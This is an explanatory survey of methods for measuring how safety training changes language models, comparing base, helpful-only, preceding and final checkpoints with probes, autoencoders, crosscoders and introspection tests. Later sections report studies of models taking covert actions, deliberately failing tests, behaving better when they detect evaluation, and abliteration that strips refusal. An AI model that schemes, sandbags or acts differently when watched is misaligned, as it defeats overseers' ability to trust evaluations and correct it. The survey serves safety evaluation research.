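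*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, suggests that the two measures differ because fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly a model uses features it already has, while adding a few chat-specific ones. A frozen autoencoder would miss the new features, but this would hardly affect next-word prediction. Those features could still be the ones that matter for a safety comparison, because a model can depend on a feature to refuse even if it rarely uses it.

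*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base autoencoders with versions further trained on chat data. The two had similar effects on prediction in a Gemma chat model, but the chat versions reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately. Their reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original direction (about 11 degrees off), compared with 0.86 for the base versions (about 31 degrees off). A developer who wants to track refusal with a frozen autoencoder should therefore check how well it reconstructs the refusal direction itself.

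### Changes in the text, the model and the features

In a transfer test, a change in the text can also look like a change in the model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They fitted autoencoders on base models processing ordinary text, then tested them on the same models processing chats and on the chat models processing chats. The unexplained share of the activations rose by about 5% when only the text changed, and by another 2–3% when the model changed as well, so most of the increase came from the text. A developer who tested the base model on web pages and the final model on conversations would wrongly attribute the text's effect to training.

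The Qwen models showed little damage at either step, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in the models' pretraining data. Autoencoders refitted on chat models using chat data did about 9% better than the frozen ones, despite training on only a quarter as much text.

Galichin and colleagues then compared which features were active in the base and chat models. They used only words whose activations differed noticeably between the two models, which were 13–17% of words depending on the layer. On those words, the overlap between the two sets of active features was only 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. The frozen autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations better than copying the base activations would have. They call this "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate. The overlap would probably be higher on ordinary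 text, since the test selected the words that had changed most.

Even when a dictionary transfers well, the features that respond most to harmful instructions can change during training. In Gemma 2 2B, the team used one frozen autoencoder to find the 64 features that responded most to these instructions in the base model and the 64 that responded most in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat list cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base list cut it only to about 70%. A developer who chose "refusal features" on the base model and followed them through training would miss most of what controls refusal in the final model.

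Part of the mismatch may come from formatting. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, while the base model received a plain version. Comparing the final model with the preceding checkpoint usually avoids this problem, because both were trained on the template.

Layer depth matters as well. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. An autoencoder trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one refitted to that model, at every depth tested except the deepest.

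In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues fitted an autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to several post-trained versions without changing it. This gave them a common set of features, so they could directly compare the activity of the "toxic persona" feature across versions. But this autoencoder could miss a feature that appeared only during post-training.

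### Options between freezing and refitting

In stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024, researchers fit an autoencoder on the base model, continue fitting it on the fine-tuned model, and track how each feature changes. This is easier than matching the features of two separately fitted autoencoders, because every feature in the new version starts from a known one in the old version. Some features would shift from the extra fitting alone, so a useful control would be to continue fitting a second copy of the autoencoder on the base model for the same length of time.

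Another option is to translate between the models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a simple map from one model's activations to another's:

h₂ ≈ M h₁ + b

Researchers have used a map between two models' activations to move autoencoders between models of different sizes, and found that small and large models represent information in very similar ways. A developer could fit such a map from the final model back to the preceding checkpoint, then apply the probe trained on that checkpoint. If the probe failed before translation but worked after it, the information is still there in a different arrangement. A failure after translation is harder to interpret, because a map fitted to reproduce activations on average may reproduce a rarely used direction badly.

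### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries by learning one dictionary for both models. Researchers run the same text x through both models and record an activation from each. An encoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of which are zero. Each feature j has two directions, one for each model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both activations:

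ĥ_base = Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants b to make both reconstructions accurate while using few features at a time. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards length zero. Researchers therefore label each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

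Δ_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is between 0.9 and 1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is between 0 and 0.1. For example, lengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model give Δ = 0.975, so the feature is chat-only. Lengths of 1.0 and 0.9 give Δ = 0.55, which makes the feature shared.

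### Features that only appear to be new

The original crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024, keeps features rare with an L1 penalty, which charges each active feature for the lengths of its directions:

penalty = f_j(x) × (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model has it too. They describe two ways this happens. One is complete shrinkage, where the feature is present but weaker in the base model. Keeping a short base direction would slightly improve the reconstruction, but the added penalty would outweigh the improvement, so training shrinks the direction to zero. The base model's share of the feature then ends up in the reconstruction error.

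In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features for the two models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared feature would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together would incur the same penalty, (0 + 1) + (1 + 0) = 2, so training does not favor the shared feature. The team found real pairs like this with identical directions.

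To detect both problems, the team introduced a check called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, and does the same for the chat model. The ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Applying the check separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error distinguishes the two problems. A shrunken feature appears in the error, and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

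The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. It doesn't penalize length directly, so it creates less pressure to shrink a weak base direction. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept in two uses two of the limited places instead of one.

The team compared the two rules on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only, but most of them failed the latent scaling check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. A researcher who counted chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder would therefore have greatly overstated how much chat training added.

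The team also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-word predictions were from the chat model's own. For the first nine words or word pieces of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ closed no more of the gap than the rest, although latent scaling still identified some that affected the predictions.

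Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over full answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct carried at least as much information about full answers as the features did. If a crosscoder shows no change relevant to safety, there may still be one in the part it couldn't reconstruct.

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were mostly active on the chat template's markers. Comparing a final model with its base model will therefore find many features related to the chat format. The final model and the preceding checkpoint would probably share those features, so comparing these two would make changes from the safety intervention easier to find.

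Minder and colleagues also caution that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates in new situations. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that old features commonly activate in new situations. A "chat-only" label is therefore weak evidence that training created a new concept.

### Finding small changes

Safety interventions are often small compared with the whole of chat training, which is a problem for a standard crosscoder. It gains more from reconstructing common shared features than rare changed ones, so it uses most of its limited places on the former. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the training objective that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

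loss_Δ = ‖(h_F − h_P) − (W_F − W_P) z‖²

Here z is the list of feature strengths, and the matrices W_F and W_P contain the features' directions for the two models. The team reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared features and excluded them from this term, so that only the remaining features could account for the difference. Some of the training text was prompts with answers from one of the two models, which gave the crosscoder more examples of how their behavior differs.

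They tested the method on ten models with known changes. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The other six had become misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened, and if the examples that most activated that feature matched the training.

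| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK-200 | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK-400 | 4 |

Kassem and colleagues count four successes for BatchTopK-200 in one passage but list five in another. They also call the other methods' failures "false positives", although they are misses, where the method found nothing that held up. All three comparison methods failed on the same three misaligned Llama models but succeeded on the three misaligned Qwen models. The results for the ten models are therefore not independent, and much of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage comes from its better performance on Llama.

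A tool that looks for differences between models might report some that don't exist. To check this, the team ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and measured what share of each feature's direction length came from one copy. All the non-shared features had values between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected of a feature that is equally important in both. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models give exactly the same activations. Two checkpoints separated by some harmless training would be a harder test and much closer to a real comparison.

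### Changing the comparison model

A simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five token positions. They translated the average difference into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. For one model trained on false facts about baking, the results included many words about cakes and cooking.

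The team gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. When the agent could also ask the models five questions, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results identified it for 39%.

In the main tests, they used the preceding checkpoint, the chat model just before fine-tuning, as the "before" model. In further tests, with five sets of false facts and two kinds of model, they used the base model instead, so the average difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent did about equally well with either comparison model, although the traces were weaker against the base. For a narrow final stage of training, the choice of comparison model therefore made little difference to how well the agent recognised the subject, but it could still greatly affect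 the measured size of the change.

This result doesn't carry over to broad safety training. The team found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. The traces also faded when they mixed unrelated text into the narrow data, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Real safety training can resemble that mixture, as with Olmo 3, whose team mixed safety examples with other training data. Finding nothing in such a model with this method is very weak evidence that the safety training changed nothing.

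Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score has the same problem, because its ten test models had also been narrowly fine-tuned. Neither study shows how well these tools would detect a typical developer's safety intervention.

### Comparing with a previous release

A frozen tool may not work at all on a previous release. If the two models have a different number of values in each activation, a probe fitted on one can't be applied to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a crosscoder for such pairs in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. It divides its dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and it can't use one model's exclusive features to rebuild the other's activations.

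The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model. One feature found only in gpt-oss-20b controlled refusals over copyright, a difference they hadn't expected. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This kind of discovery could help a developer check a new release for behaviour that existing tests don't cover.

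But most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The crosscoder has a fixed number of places for exclusive features and can fill them whether or not the models differ in important ways, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are. In tests on artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, the method found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false alarms.

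The results also depended on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder three times from different random starting points. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. If a developer ran the method once on each new release, a feature could seem to appear or disappear between releases by chance alone.

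An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may be able to describe the party's position accurately without having a matching direction for it.

### Matching the tool to the comparison

A probe is best suited to comparing the final model with the preceding checkpoint, because both accept the same prompts in the same format. Fitting a probe on each model and testing both probes on both models shows whether information was lost or moved.

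A good way to follow known features through a safety intervention is to fit an autoencoder on the preceding checkpoint and then freeze it. The developer should choose and name the features again on the final model, in case their roles have drifted, and should also refit a copy of the autoencoder, or continue fitting it, to check for anything the frozen one misses. If there are several checkpoints, as when Anthropic tracked features over Sonnet 4.5's post-training, applying one frozen autoencoder to all of them avoids matching features at every step.

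A BatchTopK crosscoder is suitable for comparing the base model with the final model, where the change is large, provided the developer checks its labels with latent scaling. For a narrow intervention, Delta-Crosscoder or average activation differences are more likely to find the change, using the preceding checkpoint as the comparison model. The crosscoder for different architectures is suitable for comparisons with a previous release. It would be a poor choice for measuring a single safety step because, in preliminary tests, it had trouble comparing base and fine-tuned versions of the same model.

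Frozen tools may also work on a helpful-only model that shares a recent ancestor with the final model, but any difference in feature activity could still come from the anti-refusal training.

Natural language autoencoders are the hardest to match across checkpoints, because the describer, the part that writes the descriptions, is a modified copy of the model under study. If a developer refits the autoencoder on the final model, the new describer is a copy of a safety-trained model and might mention harm more often even when the activations haven't changed. A frozen describer avoids that problem but may misdescribe activations that have changed. Anthropic applied its autoencoder to an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. A before-and-after version of that analysis would need to run both describers on both snapshots, the same four combinations as for the probe.

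## What happens when the same test is run on base, helpful-only and final models?

Tests of introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal activity, provide the clearest real examples of results that depend on the comparison model. These tests have been run on base, helpful-only and final versions, and the researchers know the right answer to every trial.

### Injecting a concept into Claude

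The main study is Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in October 2025 with an announcement, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey tested nine production Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. He also tested some base models, as well as unreleased helpful-only versions that shared the production models' base models.

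To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation just before the answer. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words, which left a vector v. In a new conversation, he told the model that he would inject a "thought" on half of the trials and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials he added a multiple of v to the activation h at one layer while the model answered:

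h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. A trial was a hit only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect an injected thought, and then named the right concept. A false alarm was a claimed detection on a trial with no injection. The net score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

Opus 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of trials at its best layer and strength, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The base models gave false alarms fairly often, and none had a net score above zero. Some helpful-only models also gave many false alarms, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had clearly more hits than false alarms.

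Opus 4.1 gained at least 20 points over a base model. This gain reflects the effect of its own post-training only if its own base model was among those tested, which Lindsey doesn't specify. He had no checkpoint from just before safety training, so he couldn't attribute the gain to a particular step of post-training.

The difference between final and helpful-only scores, F − H, changes sign between model generations. It is negative for some older models, whose production versions were reluctant to take part in the exercise and did worse than their helpful-only versions. It is positive for Opus 4, in the newest generation. The production versions of Opus 4 and 4.1 had the best net scores, while helpful-only Opus 4 sometimes claimed to detect thoughts about apples or elephants that nobody had injected.

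Lindsey says the helpful-only training put less emphasis on both honesty and harmlessness, so the false alarms may be a side effect of how Anthropic made those models. The results therefore don't establish that safety training used to harm introspection and now helps it. The helpful-only versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also failed to follow the answer format in another of his experiments, and he left them out of it.

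The 20% figure is imprecise because he ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and strength, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points in each direction. Luck probably also raised the hit rates somewhat, because he reported each model's best combination. He did not select the false-alarm rate this way.

### Suppressing refusal in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used a similar test on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The researchers compared the base model, the final model and an abliterated version of the final model. They counted any coherent claim of detection, whether or not the model named the right concept. These are the results at strength α = 2:

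| Version | Claimed detection after an injection | Claimed detection without one | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 |
| Abliterated | 63.8% | 7.3% | +56.5 |
| Final | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |

The final model's net score is 11 to 14 points higher than the base model's but 45.7 points lower than the abliterated model's. A developer who compared it only with the base model would report that post-training created the ability, while one who compared it only with the abliterated model would report that something in post-training suppressed it.

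Both reports could be right. The team thinks that post-training makes detection possible but also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which affects their willingness to report thoughts rather than their ability to detect them. To check this, the team trained five final models on pairs of answers, with the model claiming a functional counterpart to human feelings in the preferred one. Net scores rose in all five at α = 2, with false alarms near zero. Training on emotional phrasing alone sharply raised false alarms.

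The size of each difference depends heavily on the settings. At α = 4, the final model detected 38.2% of injections, still with no false alarms, while the base model's net score was −2.7. The gain over the base model was therefore 40.9 points, about three times the gain at α = 2. But the two models claimed to detect an injection almost equally often when there was one, so a report that left out false alarms would show almost no change.

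The team compared the abliterated model with the final model at α = 2 because the abliterated model became less coherent at higher strengths. That setting is unfavourable to the final model, which trails by 45.7 points there but by 18.3 if each model is scored at the better of its settings reported here. If a detection counts only when the model also names the concept, as in Lindsey's scoring, the final model scores 4.6 at α = 2 and the abliterated one 24.1 − 7.3 = 16.8, a gap of 12.2 points.

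Abliteration also raised net scores in four other open models, with the largest gain for each ranging from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help. The gains are rough estimates because the team searched many layers and strengths and had only 10 control trials at each setting.

The team found features in Gemma that push the answer towards "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. An injection suppresses them, which lets the model answer "yes". The most important of these features behaved this way in both the final and the abliterated model, but much less clearly in the base model. The final model is therefore close to the abliterated one on this internal measure, even though its answers differ greatly from those of both other models.

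### Which training stage made the difference?

Google hasn't released Gemma's intermediate checkpoints, so the team turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, which has one for each stage. It also repeated preference training itself, starting from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and using 5,000 of the published answer pairs. The table gives net scores at α = 4:

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Net score |
|---|---|
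| Official checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official checkpoint after preference training | +9.8 |
| Team's preference training, all subjects | +14.4 |
| Team's training without safety examples | +11.5 |
| Team's training on safety examples only | +3.8 |
| Team's training with the preferred answer picked at random | +0.6 |

Preference training raised the official model's score by 21.3 points. The base model also gave many false alarms, so comparing the official model with it would show an improvement too, but not which training stage caused it.

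Comparing with the fine-tuned checkpoint can also overstate the effect of safety training. Training on safety examples alone raised the score by 15.3 points, but training with randomly chosen preferences raised it by 12.1, even though those pairs can't have taught the model which answers to prefer. The 3.2-point difference is within the margins of error. Training without the safety examples still gave a score of +11.5. Preference training in general seems to have raised the score, and the safety examples weren't necessary.

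The negative starting score may partly come from the grading, which counted incoherent answers as "no". Injections make some answers incoherent, so a model that says yes at random will get fewer "yes" grades on injection trials than on control trials.

Preference training explains much less in Gemma. The team's best attempt to train the base model this way raised its score to +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's final model. That gain covers only 7.3 of the 40.9 points between the base and final models, so something else in Google's post-training must also raise the score.

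### What does a "yes" show?

A LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy*, argues that injections mostly make models less sure of whatever they would have answered. Its author tested 14 open models and measured how strongly each one favoured yes over no, using the log-odds

d = ln(p_yes / p_no)

When d is negative, the model favours no. Injecting a concept raised d on the question about injected thoughts, but also on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" On average, d rose only 0.013 more on the question about injected thoughts than on the other questions, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to +0.163. This difference ranged from −2.83 to +4.14 across individual models, so the average doesn't rule out a real effect in some of them.

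If this explanation is right, comparing checkpoints by hit rate can be misleading. In an invented example, an injection raises d by 3 in two checkpoints. One starts at d = −2, so its chance of saying yes goes from 12% to 73%. The other has a stronger tendency to say no and starts at d = −8, so its chance goes from 0.03% to 0.7%. The injection had the same effect on d in both, but judging by hit rates, the first checkpoint would seem much better at detecting it. Safety training that teaches a model to deny having thoughts could produce this difference.

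Lindsey had tried to rule out a general push towards yes by injecting concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated questions, and the model didn't answer yes more often. But according to the post, a large shift in d can leave the answers unchanged when the model already strongly favours one answer.

A researcher on another introspection study, *Latent Introspection* (2026), objected that the post's author left the injection running while the model answered. That study injects a concept earlier in the conversation and switches the injection off before the model answers. A model that still names the concept must be drawing on something stored from earlier, which a general push towards yes wouldn't explain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested pairs of easily detected concepts and found that for 23% of the pairs, pushing the activations in either of two opposite directions led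 the model to report an injection, which a single "yes" direction couldn't do. The objection about a general push towards yes is still a good reason to publish d for each checkpoint alongside the hit rates.

### Getting a fair answer from a base model

A base model continues the text it is given, and a conversation in which a researcher offers to inject thoughts into an AI may well continue with the AI noticing one. That could explain the base model's false-alarm rate of 42.3% even if the model never tried to introspect.

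The Gemma team gave the base model a plain-text conversation with the labels "User" and "Assistant". On the final model, plain text, reversed roles and no roles all lowered the detection rate, but false alarms stayed at zero, so plain text alone doesn't explain the base model's false alarms. But the final model also reported injections that hadn't happened when the team named the characters Alice and Bob or asked for a story.

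Running the final model in the base model's format separates the two effects. If F_chat and F_plain are the final model's scores in its own template and in plain text, and B_plain is the base model's score, then

F_chat − B_plain = (F_plain − B_plain) + (F_chat − F_plain)

The first bracket compares the models in the same format, and the second is the effect of the format on the final model.

Changing the prompt can affect results as much as training does. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% success rate with Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than Opus 4.1, but performance fell sharply when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions or reworded the yes-or-no question. In *Latent Introspection*, adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work raised one Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to nearly 40%, an increase about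 as large as the gap between base and final Gemma at α = 4.

Base models can also be harder to grade. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave identical prompts to the base and final versions of Olmo 3 7B. The base model's replies averaged 433 tokens and the final model's 31. A rule-based refusal detector gave no useful information about the base model, so the researchers had a language model classify all 840 of the base model's replies. A developer who relied on the rules could have mistaken a difference in writing style for a difference in safety.

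### Telling both models that it is a test

That study was mainly about evaluation awareness. The researchers presented the same requests as part of an internal safety evaluation, as real use, or with no context, and measured how often each version refused or complied harmfully. These are the changes from base to final, in percentage points:

| Context in the prompt | Change in refusals | Change in harmful compliance |
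|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | +33.6 | −22.5 |
| Real use | +18.6 | −13.3 |
| None | +21.8 | −13.2 |

Post-training made the model safer in all three contexts, but the increase in refusals was nearly twice as large when the prompt mentioned an evaluation as when it mentioned real use. Part of the reason is that the two versions responded to the context in opposite ways. The base model refused 10.7 points less often in an evaluation than in real use. Adding the changes in the table, the final model refused 4.3 points more often:

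−10.7 + (33.6 − 18.6) = +4.3

A developer who tests both versions only under an evaluation prompt would therefore overstate how much training changed behaviour in ordinary use. The study covers only 20 requests and one pair of models, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The reversal in refusals is better supported than the reversal in harmful compliance, because the base model's difference in harmful compliance between evaluation and real use narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

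The base model is a poor reference point for evaluation awareness. It has no deployment to distinguish from a test, and a phrase such as "internal safety evaluation" may just change what kind of document it continues.

### Safety tests on every stage of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 makes it possible to run ordinary safety tests on each stage of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7B model on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two sets of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% and 35.4% of them respectively. The table shows how the rate of unsafe answers in each final model differs from the rate in two earlier checkpoints, in percentage points:

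| Final model and test | Compared with the base model | Compared with the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | −35.1 | +0.9 |
| Instruct, AILuminate | −25.6 | +5.0 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | −31.4 | −1.3 |
| Think, AILuminate | −20.1 | +1.5 |

Every result is a large improvement over the base model, but three of the four are slightly worse than the fine-tuned checkpoint. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both lines, and the later reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. On that test, the Instruct model is therefore safer than both its base and the preference-trained checkpoint, but marginally less safe than the fine-tuned one. The 0.9-point difference is small enough to be noise, but the 5-point rise on AILuminate roughly doubled the unsafe rate, from 4.8% to 9.8%.

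The choice of test can also reverse a result. After preference training, the 7B Think model improved on the safety tests that Ettinger and colleagues used during development but got worse on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. A report that included only the first set of tests could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from one that included only the second.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found a much larger change on harmful role-play prompts. Olmo 3 7B answered a group of these prompts harmfully 39.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 70.0% after preference training. The researchers chose the group because their method suggested that the model became vulnerable to these prompts during preference training, so the 30.7-point rise isn't an estimate of the effect on harmful requests in general. It does show that an average can hide a serious loss of safety in one area.

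Post-training had a more consistent effect on an internal measure, the error of probes for whether a statement is true. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted these probes on Olmo 3's base, fine-tuned, preference-trained and final versions. Post-training lowered their error at both model sizes, however many labelled examples the researchers used. Evidently, more accurate information about truth in the activations didn't guarantee fewer unsafe answers.

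As with InternLM2, it can be unclear which Olmo 3 checkpoint to treat as the base. In the same study, the 7B model's probe error was 0.151 after the first stage of pretraining, 0.105 after the second, and 0.111 in the released base model. Using the first-stage checkpoint as the base instead of the released model would make the improvement from later training look about 0.04 larger.

### Open models that outsiders can test

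The Allen Institute's OLMo models have the most complete set of checkpoints of any family in these studies. At 7B, Olmo 3 has a base model, the RL-Zero models, and checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in both the Instruct and Think lines. OLMo-3.1-32B has a base model and a checkpoint after each of those three stages. For Gemma 3, outsiders can compare the base and final models but can't trace a change to one stage of training.

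These OLMo checkpoints don't include a helpful-only model, so anyone who wants one has to make it. Abliteration takes the least computing power. The institute's training scripts are also public, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used them for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on OLMo 2. An outsider with enough computing power could rerun those stages without the safety examples, keeping everything else unchanged, to get a helpful-only model whose training is fully known.

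## When is the immediately preceding checkpoint the right comparison?

The preceding checkpoint is the right comparison when a developer wants to know how one safety intervention changed one model. It has the same architecture, pretraining and instruction training as the final model, so subtracting its score from the final model's cancels out whatever those contributed. It also accepts prompts in the same format and usually answers in a similar style, which avoids most of the problems with testing base models.

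The argument depends on the intervention being a distinct step, with checkpoints saved immediately before and after it. Researchers can arrange that in an experiment, but the steps in a production training run are usually less clearly separated.

### Anti-scheming training for o3 and o4-mini

An experiment published in 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, comes close to the ideal. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they trained versions of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini not to scheme (secretly pursue a goal of their own). The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model a written set of principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts.

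Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the team counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. Its 26 evaluations included more than 180 environments and differed greatly from the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | −12.6 points |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | −8.4 points |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold.

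The team also tried a harder starting point, a model it had first trained to pursue a hidden goal. The anti-scheming training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further red-teaming still found misbehaviour.

### How much of the fall is test-taking?

After the training, the models' written reasoning more often mentioned being tested. This makes the headline result harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Comparing against the preceding checkpoint doesn't solve this problem. If the training taught the models both to avoid covert actions and to spot tests, F − P correctly includes the effects of both, but only the first would reliably carry over to ordinary use.

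The team intervened on awareness of being tested and measured the effect on behaviour. Awareness reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them, so the team couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Some arithmetic shows why the size of that part is hard to pin down. If a is the share of runs in which the model is aware of the test, and the covert-action rates in aware and unaware runs are r_aware and r_unaware, the overall rate is

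R = a × r_aware + (1 − a) × r_unaware

Here are invented numbers that give a fall similar to o3's:

| | Share of runs aware | Rate when aware | Rate when unaware | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 2% | 14% | 12.8% |
| After | 40% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

If only the share of aware runs had changed, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 14 = 9.2%. By that calculation, the rise in awareness accounts for 3.6 of the 12.4 points. If the two rates had fallen first, the overall rate would have dropped to 0.55%, and the rise in awareness would have removed only another 0.15 points. Both calculations are valid, so there is no single "share due to awareness" to report.

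The rate in unaware runs is more useful. In this example it fell from 14% to 0.6%, a large improvement that a change in the share of aware runs can't explain. But a model tends to notice the least realistic tests, so the aware and unaware runs may involve different scenarios. Changing a model's awareness within the same scenario, as the team did, avoids that problem.

A model may also be aware that it is being tested without showing it in its readable reasoning. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model that interprets another model's activations in words. In a contrived blackmail scenario, many transcripts that never mentioned a test still showed signs of awareness in the activations.

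The scoring rule was generous, though. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the oracle's reading of any one token suggested awareness. If each reading had a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per response would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The absolute rate is therefore much less trustworthy than a comparison between two versions scored the same way.

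Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.6's internal awareness of being tested. It subtracted the activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about a test, then inhibited the resulting direction while the model worked. In the automated behavioural audit, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Inhibiting three other awareness directions, or random directions, had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero.

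Suppressing awareness of testing in both the preceding checkpoint and the final model would show how much of an improvement remains when that awareness is lower. The result would need careful interpretation because, as Anthropic points out, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing the thought removes a protection that would also work in real use.

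### Features that changed during Claude's training

Evaluation awareness also turned up when Anthropic examined which sparse autoencoder features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more or less active between post-training checkpoints. Anthropic later described the increase in evaluation awareness on alignment evaluations as dramatic.

This is a more alarming result than a comparison with a previous release could give, because it shows that the growth happened during one model's training. It still doesn't identify the cause, because post-training includes instruction training, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks and safety training, and any of them could teach a model to recognise an artificial scenario. To attribute the growth to one of them, Anthropic would need to take the same measurement just before and just after it.

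If the first checkpoint comes from before the model learned the assistant format, the analysis will pick up many chat-related features, as the Gemma crosscoder did.

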